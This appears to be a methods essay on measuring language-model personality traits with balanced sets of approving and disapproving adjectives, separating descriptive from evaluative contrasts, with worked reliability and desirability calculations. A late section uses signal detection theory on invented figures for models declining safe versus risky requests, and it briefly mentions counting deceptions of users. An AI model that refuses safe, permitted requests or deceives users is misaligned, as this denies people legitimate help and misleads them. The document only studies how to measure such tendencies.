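| Trusting others | sceptical, distrustful | trusting, gullible |

The first three sets follow Peabody, and the next two are translated from the German list. The set on trust has the same structure, but it should pass the three tests before anyone uses it. Researchers could also give the third test to the language models. If a model doesn't rate a sceptical person as likely to be distrustful, researchers shouldn't average its ratings of those two words.

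People describe themselves inconsistently even with good sets. Borkenau and Ostendorf's participants rated themselves on a scale from *lax* to *firm* and on another from *severe* to *lenient*. In 66% of cases they chose the favourable side both times, firm rather than lax but also lenient rather than severe. Their friends and relatives did the same in 61% of cases.

Some of these answers may be accurate, because disapproving words tend to describe more extreme behaviour. From strictest to most relaxed, the order is severe, firm, lenient, lax, so someone in the middle is firmer than a lax person and more lenient than a severe one. Borkenau and Ostendorf doubt that this explains much of their result. When participants gave the most favourable answer on one scale, about 75% of their answers on the other scale were favourable too.

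Extremeness still affects how to interpret the evaluative contrast, E. Suppose timid, cautious, bold and rash lie at −2, −1, +1 and +2 on a line, and a model rates each word at 6 minus its distance from the model's own position. A model at 0 rates cautious and bold 5, and timid and rash 4, so its E is 1 even though its ratings involve no self-flattery. If the model moves to −1, the descriptive contrast, D, rises from 0 to 2 and E stays at 1. Extremeness therefore distorts D less than E.

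### Writing the items and prompts

Single adjectives leave a model to decide what counts as timid. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) rewrites trait statements as concrete behaviour. "Tends to be lazy" becomes "leaves the laundry until there is nothing left to wear", for example. Laundry is no use for a language model, but the same approach works with tasks that models do. Here are four possible items for a model that edits files and databases:

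| | Approving | Disapproving |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes few risks** | Makes a backup before changing a database. | Asks permission before correcting a spelling mistake. |
| **Takes many risks** | Tries an unproven method on a copy when the usual one fails. | Tries an unproven method on the only copy. |

Concrete items also help with a second problem, which is that models differ in how willing they are to claim feelings. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, one component accounted for 47.1% of the variation in 50 models' scores on 45 questionnaires. Three psychology interns rated a sample of the items, and models high on the component tended to agree more with items rated as being about inner life and less with items rated as desirable. Each tendency remained after controlling for the other. Matching items on desirability alone would therefore leave part of this component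 in place.

The word *timid* suggests fear, while *cautious* doesn't necessarily. If a model lowers its rating of *timid* by two points because it denies having fears, D falls by 1 and E rises by 1, even though its attitude to risk hasn't changed. An item about asking permission avoids this problem.

To test behaviour and activations, the researcher needs four instructions, one for each cell, and a single list of questions to use with all of them. Zeng and colleagues wrote questions for 53 traits, in areas from teaching to multi-step computer tasks. They made each question self-contained and varied the length, so that differences between areas would not come from some prompts being harder. A balanced test needs the same care across its four cells.

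Raters should then judge the finished items, because the desirability of a word may not carry over to a sentence. Wu and Yang (2025) had OpenAI's o3 rewrite a 50-item Big Five questionnaire in neutral language, and 203 people answered either the old or the new version. Correlations with a desirability scale fell for several items, but inconsistently. The two versions also failed tests of metric and scalar invariance, which means that not all items reflected the traits as strongly as before, and that people with the same level of a trait could get different scores on the two versions.

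### Comparing models

Each model rates every item in a new conversation, several times, with the answer scale reversed half the time. The researcher calculates D and E for each group of four items and averages them for each model. Repeating an item reduces random variation in the answers, but it can't remove the peculiarities of that item, so the test needs many groups of four. If *V* is the variance of the models' true D scores, *W* is how much D varies between groups of items within a model, and *K* is the number of groups, then:

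reliability of D = V / (V + W/K)

With V at 0.25 and W at 1, reliability is 0.20 for a single group of four, 0.71 for ten groups and 0.83 for 20. If the variance of the models' D scores is no greater than W/K, the test shows no difference between them beyond error.

The two confounded pairs give a quick check on whether models differ more in approval (E) or in description (D). Cautious minus rash equals E + D, and bold minus timid equals E − D. The covariance of these two differences across models is var(E) − var(D), so it is positive if E varies more and negative if D does. Noise of the same size in all four ratings cancels out. In the German self-ratings, the corresponding correlation averaged −0.04 over the 20 sets and ranged from −0.36 to 0.28, so on average people differed about as much in how favourably they described themselves as in what they described.

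Two control conditions should come before any comparison. In the first, testers tell the model to take fewer risks, using both flattering and unflattering versions of the instruction, and D should rise. In the second, they tell it to make the best possible impression, and E should rise while D doesn't change. If D changes in the second condition, the items aren't balanced for that model.

Different methods of measuring D should also agree. Contreras found almost no correlation between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings of their replies, so a difference in self-reported D could easily be a difference in self-description only. Models with accessible activations allow a third measure. Average activations under the two low-risk prompts are set to +1 and those under the two high-risk prompts to −1, and the score is where the model's ordinary activations fall between them. This puts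 models with different internals on one scale, although a model that responds only weakly to the prompts will have endpoints that are too close together.

### When the words do not quite match

Suppose raters give these desirability scores on a nine-point scale:

| | Approving | Disapproving | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes few risks** | cautious: 7.0 | timid: 3.5 | 5.25 |
| **Takes many risks** | bold: 6.4 | rash: 2.4 | 4.40 |

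The low-risk words are 0.85 points more desirable on average. Suppose two models lean neither towards nor away from risk, but one raises its self-rating by 0.5 for each point of desirability and the other by 0.8. The first gets a D of 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 and the second gets 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68. They appear to differ in caution by 0.255, which is the 0.3 difference between their slopes multiplied by the 0.85 mismatch in desirability.

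If every model responds equally to desirability, a mismatch adds the same amount to every D and doesn't affect comparisons between models. But models do seem to differ in slope, meaning how strongly they favour desirable answers, and a mismatch then creates false gaps between their D scores. If the true D scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the reliability example, a false gap of 0.255 is about half a standard deviation.

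The desirability ratings can also be used to correct D. The approving words average 6.7 and the disapproving ones 2.95, a gap of 3.75, so a model that responds only to desirability will have a D of about 0.23 times its E (0.85/3.75). Subtracting 0.23 × E from D gives both invented models a score of zero. But E also reflects the extremeness of the words and any real merits of the model, so the correction can remove too much. A better remedy is to add a second set on risk in which the high-risk words are slightly more desirable, and average the results from the two sets.

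### Whose approval to match

Okada and colleagues' raters judged each characteristic "for an adult person", but people may want different things from an assistant. *SAC* (2025), a framework for measuring and adjusting personality in language models, reports that all the models it tested scored 2 or lower out of 5 on distrust, anxiety and emotionality. Their scores varied more on assertiveness, dutifulness and orderliness. The low scores may reflect a norm for assistants or a real tendency the models share.

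If distrust is less desirable in an assistant than in an adult, a set of trust items balanced for adults will be unbalanced for assistants. Lowering the desirability of *distrustful* by one point lowers the average for its pole by half a point. The assistant's role also matters, since users might welcome boldness from a model that suggests plots for novels but dislike it in one that manages their accounts. Raters should therefore judge the items for both an adult and an assistant in a stated role, and the final test should use items that balance in both cases. Raters should also rate competence and warmth separately, because there may be at least these two kinds of approval.

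Items that are balanced in one language may not be balanced in another. Saucier and colleagues note that it is hard to translate even a single adjective so that its favourability, familiarity and descriptive meaning all match the original. Borkenau and Ostendorf developed their own German sets and advised researchers working in English to use Peabody's terms instead of translating theirs. Researchers who test a language model in several languages should likewise collect new desirability ratings in each.

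Model raters are cheap, but they may not be accurate enough. Leistner and colleagues found that GPT-4o's desirability ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's, but they consider it a workable substitute for human raters only in conventional Western samples. GPT-4o also gave more extreme ratings, with a standard deviation of 31.9 on a 100-point scale against 27.6 for people. This wider spread matters little, because stretching the scale doesn't change a gap of zero between two ratings.

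The remaining disagreement has a larger effect. With a correlation of 0.95, using GPT-4o's ratings to predict the human ratings would typically give errors of about 9 points. If the errors on the four words are independent, the gap between the two poles has an error of the same size, which is about 0.7 on a nine-point scale. A set that is perfectly balanced according to GPT-4o's ratings could therefore easily have a mismatch close to the 0.85 in the example. Given the reliability that Leistner and colleagues report, averaging ratings from about 15 people would leave an error of roughly 0.3.

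However, the distortion in a model's answers depends on what that model treats as desirable, which neither people nor GPT-4o can determine. The instruction to make a good impression can help reveal this. If it raises a model's E by 2 points and its D by 0.5, the model treats the low-risk words as more desirable. Researchers can select items using human ratings, then use this check to find out for which models the selection worked.

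### Traits with no approving word

Cruelty has no balanced set, because the words for it differ only in how negative they are. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025), a study of bias in vision-language models, lists average ratings of how positive or negative trait words are. *Cruel* has −2.67, *brutal* −2.35, *vicious* −2.30 and *cold-blooded* −2.21, compared with +2.29 for *generous*. A surgeon or a strict coach may be praised for causing pain, but nobody would then call the behaviour cruel, because disapproval is part of the word's meaning.

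A researcher could fill the other three cells with *kind*, *soft* and *cruel* and compare the two disapproving words, but most of the mismatch would remain because being cruel is far worse than being soft. Another option is to measure a narrower trait that has a word for each of the four cells, such as how severely a model criticises poor work, using *firm*, *severe*, *lenient* and *lax*. A high score would show severity, which is not the same as cruelty.

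Moral traits often have this problem. Peabody and Goldberg found a factor beyond the Big Five in ratings of how similar trait words are in meaning. They called it Values, and it included honest–dishonest, moral–immoral and fair–unfair. Without the disapproval, *immoral* hardly describes any particular behaviour. Honesty is more promising because the German sets include *diplomatic* as an approving counterpart to *dishonest*, but the match is loose. Diplomatic people may leave things unsaid without ever lying, and *dishonest*, at −2.55, is nearly as damning as *cruel*.

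Some purposes do not require holding desirability constant. Someone who wants to know whether a model deceives its users can count deceptions. That count measures bad behaviour, and they should not present it as a neutral difference in personality.

### Caution and judgement

The most serious objection to balanced sets is that the disapproving words carry information beyond disapproval. *Rash* describes someone who takes risks that are not worth taking, and *timid* describes someone who avoids risks that are worth taking. On this view, the evaluative contrast measures bad judgement, and a test that sets it aside misses a real difference between models.

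The objection is right about E, but it leaves D intact, because willingness to take risks and skill at judging them can vary separately. An illustration with behaviour shows how. The figures are invented, and these models are unrelated to the ones rated on the four words earlier. Each receives some requests that are risky and some that are safe but look alarming:

| | Risky requests declined | Safe requests declined | Discrimination | Threshold |
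|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Model B | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | +0.38 |
| Model C | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

The last two columns come from *signal detection theory*, a standard way to separate how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. It assumes that every request gives the model an impression of danger. These impressions follow a bell curve for safe requests and another of the same width, but with a higher average, for risky ones. The model declines a request whenever the impression exceeds the model's threshold.

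Let *H* be the share of risky requests that a model declines and *F* the share of safe ones. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.3) is −0.52. Then:

- discrimination = z(H) − z(F), the distance between the two curves
- threshold = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2, measured from the point midway between them

For Model A, discrimination is 1.28 + 0.52, or about 1.81 using unrounded values, and the threshold is −(1.28 − 0.52)/2 = −0.38. For Model B, z(0.7) is 0.52 and z(0.1) is −1.28, which gives the same discrimination and a threshold of +0.38. The two models have equally good judgement about which requests are risky, but A is more cautious and declines at a weaker sign of danger. Model C has better judgement than either.

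The four words can also describe the behaviour behind these figures. Declining a risky request is cautious and helping with it is rash, while declining a safe one is timid and helping with it is bold. If these shares replace the ratings, D is H + F − 1 and E is H − F. Model A has a D of 0.2 and Model B a D of −0.2, and both have an E of 0.6. In behaviour, then, E roughly measures judgement, which is consistent with the objection, and D roughly measures caution.

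Neither A nor B is better in general. If risky and safe requests are equally common, A's threshold is close to ideal when helping with a risky request does about twice as much harm as refusing a safe one, and B's is close to ideal when the reverse is true. A fair test of caution should therefore use situations in which the two mistakes do about equal harm, or tell the model how harmful each one is.

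The calculation depends on who decides which requests are risky. If a model has better information than the people who labelled the requests, its discrimination will look too low. Shares of 0% and 100% have no finite *z*, so researchers usually adjust them slightly when a model declines every risky request or no safe ones.

### Reading the results

With D and E from both self-reports and behaviour, the main patterns would mean the following:

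| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| D differs between models, and the methods agree | The models differ in the trait at equal desirability |
| D differs in self-reports only | The models describe themselves differently but do not act differently |
| D differs in behaviour only | The models act differently, but their self-descriptions miss it |
| E differs and D does not | The models differ in self-flattery or in real merit |
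| Neither differs | The models are alike, or the test is too imprecise |

Behaviour can help interpret a difference in E. If the models that describe themselves most favourably are also best at telling risky requests from safe ones, their self-descriptions are partly justified. Borkenau and Ostendorf found some sign of this in people: participants who chose more favourable words also got higher ratings for conscientiousness from their friends and relatives (a correlation of 0.36) and lower ratings for neuroticism (−0.20). The participants chose these raters themselves, which a study of models can avoid.

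When neither contrast differs between two models, the control conditions show how sensitive the test is. If an instruction to take slightly fewer risks clearly changes D, the test would probably have detected a difference of that size between the models.

Measuring agreement between methods requires a large panel of models. An estimated correlation of 0.40 between self-reported and behavioural D would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.69 with 25 models, and about 0.14 to 0.61 with 50. Several versions of one developer's model provide less information than the same number of unrelated models, because they may share training data and methods.
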